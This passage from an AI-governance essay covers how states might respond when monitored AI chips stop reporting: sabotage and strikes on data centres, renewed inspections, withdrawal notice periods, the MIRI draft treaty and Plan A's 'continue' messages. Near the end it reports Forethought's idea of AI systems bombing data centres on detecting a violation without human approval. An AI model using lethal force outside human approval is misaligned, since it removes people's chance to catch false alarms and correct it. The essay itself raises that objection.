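5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

These actions work on unlocked chips because they target the software, power, cooling or buildings that the chips depend on. A missile could destroy a known data centre within hours of an order. Covert sabotage might need months of preparation to get into the rival's systems, so a state would have to begin before any warning. Open defeat would help attackers choose targets, since the chip register shows the last reported location of each chip that has stopped reporting. But the defector could move the chips, and an attack on them would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

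Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a state could protect its data centres by building them underground. They estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which would give rivals several more years to sabotage it.

A false alarm is most dangerous here, because an innocent country with nuclear weapons might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make the escalation ladder common knowledge so that nobody misreads a limited attack. They also want data centres built far from cities. They think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, which could spare data centres that only run ordinary AI services.

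Their second step, covert sabotage, fits badly with an agreement that relies on signals from chips. If a rival secretly made a state's chips fail more often, more of them would stop reporting, and other states could mistake the victim for a defector. The parties would have good reason to ban covert sabotage of monitored chips, at least until they had formally found a breach.

### Sending inspectors back

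Renewed inspection can begin within a day or two if the government agrees, and it is the only one of these responses that can clear an innocent state. Inspectors could also count the unlocked chips, watch operators switch them off, and then fit new enclosures. They would struggle to find out what the chips had computed during the gap, so rebuilding trust might require stricter terms, such as fewer chips or permanent inspectors at the site.

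An inspection after a false alarm carries little risk of escalation, though the inspected country may fear for its military secrets. The greater danger is that a real defector accepts inspectors in principle and then argues for weeks about where they may go. Other states could limit this danger by preparing their other responses during the talks.

### Leaving lawfully

A state may also want to leave the agreement without breaking it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends allowing withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. Its author, Finke, imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house them. The members would need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Finke based the notice period on the fastest build so far, which took about four months,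 although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12.

This reasoning suits a threat from outside the agreement, but a member that wants to leave and race already has its data centres. Construction times therefore matter less than how long the other members need to restart. Four months would be barely enough for the 30 days of decision and 60 days of execution assumed above.

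Four months would be fairly short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, it falls at the 28th percentile. The treaties Finke compares vary widely:

| Agreement | Notice period | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Nobody has left |
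| START | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without withdrawing |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal, but many members do not recognise it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three.)

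A notice period makes it easier to judge a state whose chips stop reporting without warning. Without one, the state could switch off its attestations and say that it had just left the agreement, as it was entitled to do. It could not say this if it had to give four months' notice and keep reporting until the notice expired. If its chips stopped reporting without notice, either they would have a fault or the state would be in breach. The agreement could set a deadline for the state to repair the fault or admit inspectors, and treat any longer gap in reporting as a breach, so other states would not have to prove that the chips were doing forbidden work.

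Under general treaty law, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend their own obligations. They could then restart development without waiting out a notice period, which would also save time.

Lawful withdrawal would also take away most of a racing state's surprise. If the state gave four months' notice, complied until the end and then began the 220-day breakout, other states would have about 340 days of warning instead of 206. A government that goes silent without notice has chosen to give up the legal protection of lawful withdrawal, which makes an aggressive motive more likely.

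The rule needs to cover suspension as well, or a state could copy Russia and stop cooperating while claiming to still be a member. The parties would also have to enforce small reporting duties from the beginning, because when most members are late, other states can infer almost nothing about a government's intentions from a missing report. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, members' plans for cutting emissions were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had submitted them by September.

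### What draft agreements prescribe when monitoring stops

The most detailed rules are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft would ban large AI training runs and create an international agency to monitor chips. If the agency decided that its methods no longer gave enough assurance about some chips, their operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that they stayed off. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agency certified that they had been destroyed.

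Under this rule, an honest government whose chips stopped reporting would lose computing time while engineers repaired the fault, but nobody would need to decide immediately whether it was lying. A government that kept the chips running would break the treaty even if they had stopped reporting by accident.

The draft also sets deadlines for disputes. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, a 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote, and the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. While they wait, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint if the council voted promptly, but the draft sets no deadline for that vote or for a finding of violation.

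The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on this council but no vetoes. That would remove one obstacle to acting against a great power, though a great power might refuse to join on those terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts instead with a council led by the United States and China. A smaller council could decide faster, but it would struggle to act if either country was the suspect.

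After finding a violation, the council in the MIRI draft could demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Under the draft, members should try sanctions first except in an emergency. They promise not to treat a proportionate protective action as a provocation, but a government whose data centres were under attack would probably break that promise.

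Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must move its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment out of the country or make them permanently inoperable. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. A lawful exit would therefore not help a state that wanted to race, and other members would have a year to check that it had given up the hardware. The terms are so severe that a government determined to leave might prefer to break them.

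Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, relies on a faster and more destructive response. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If either country discovered that the other had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres within its reach.

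*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes a less violent version in which each owner destroys its data centres as it retreats. Both countries would then fall back on older chips held in "cold storage", in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. These provisions might well be needed, since another of the plan's authors estimates about a 50% chance that such a slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

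The "continue" messages are a form of operating licence, so they would not stop chips that a defector had already unlocked. Destroying the data centres would stop those chips, though the defector might already have moved copies of its models elsewhere. Forethought thinks the country that discovered the breach would also have a strong reason not to carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. By Forethought's calculation, China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth.

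The commitment would also have to outlast the leaders who made it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the plan would spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for lacking real decision procedures, which would make it harder for a new government to know when it should act.

As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would almost eliminate the decision delay, but it would remove the last chance for people to notice that a storm or a faulty update had stopped the chips from reporting. Automatically switching off chips that stop reporting would be much safer, because engineers could switch them on again.
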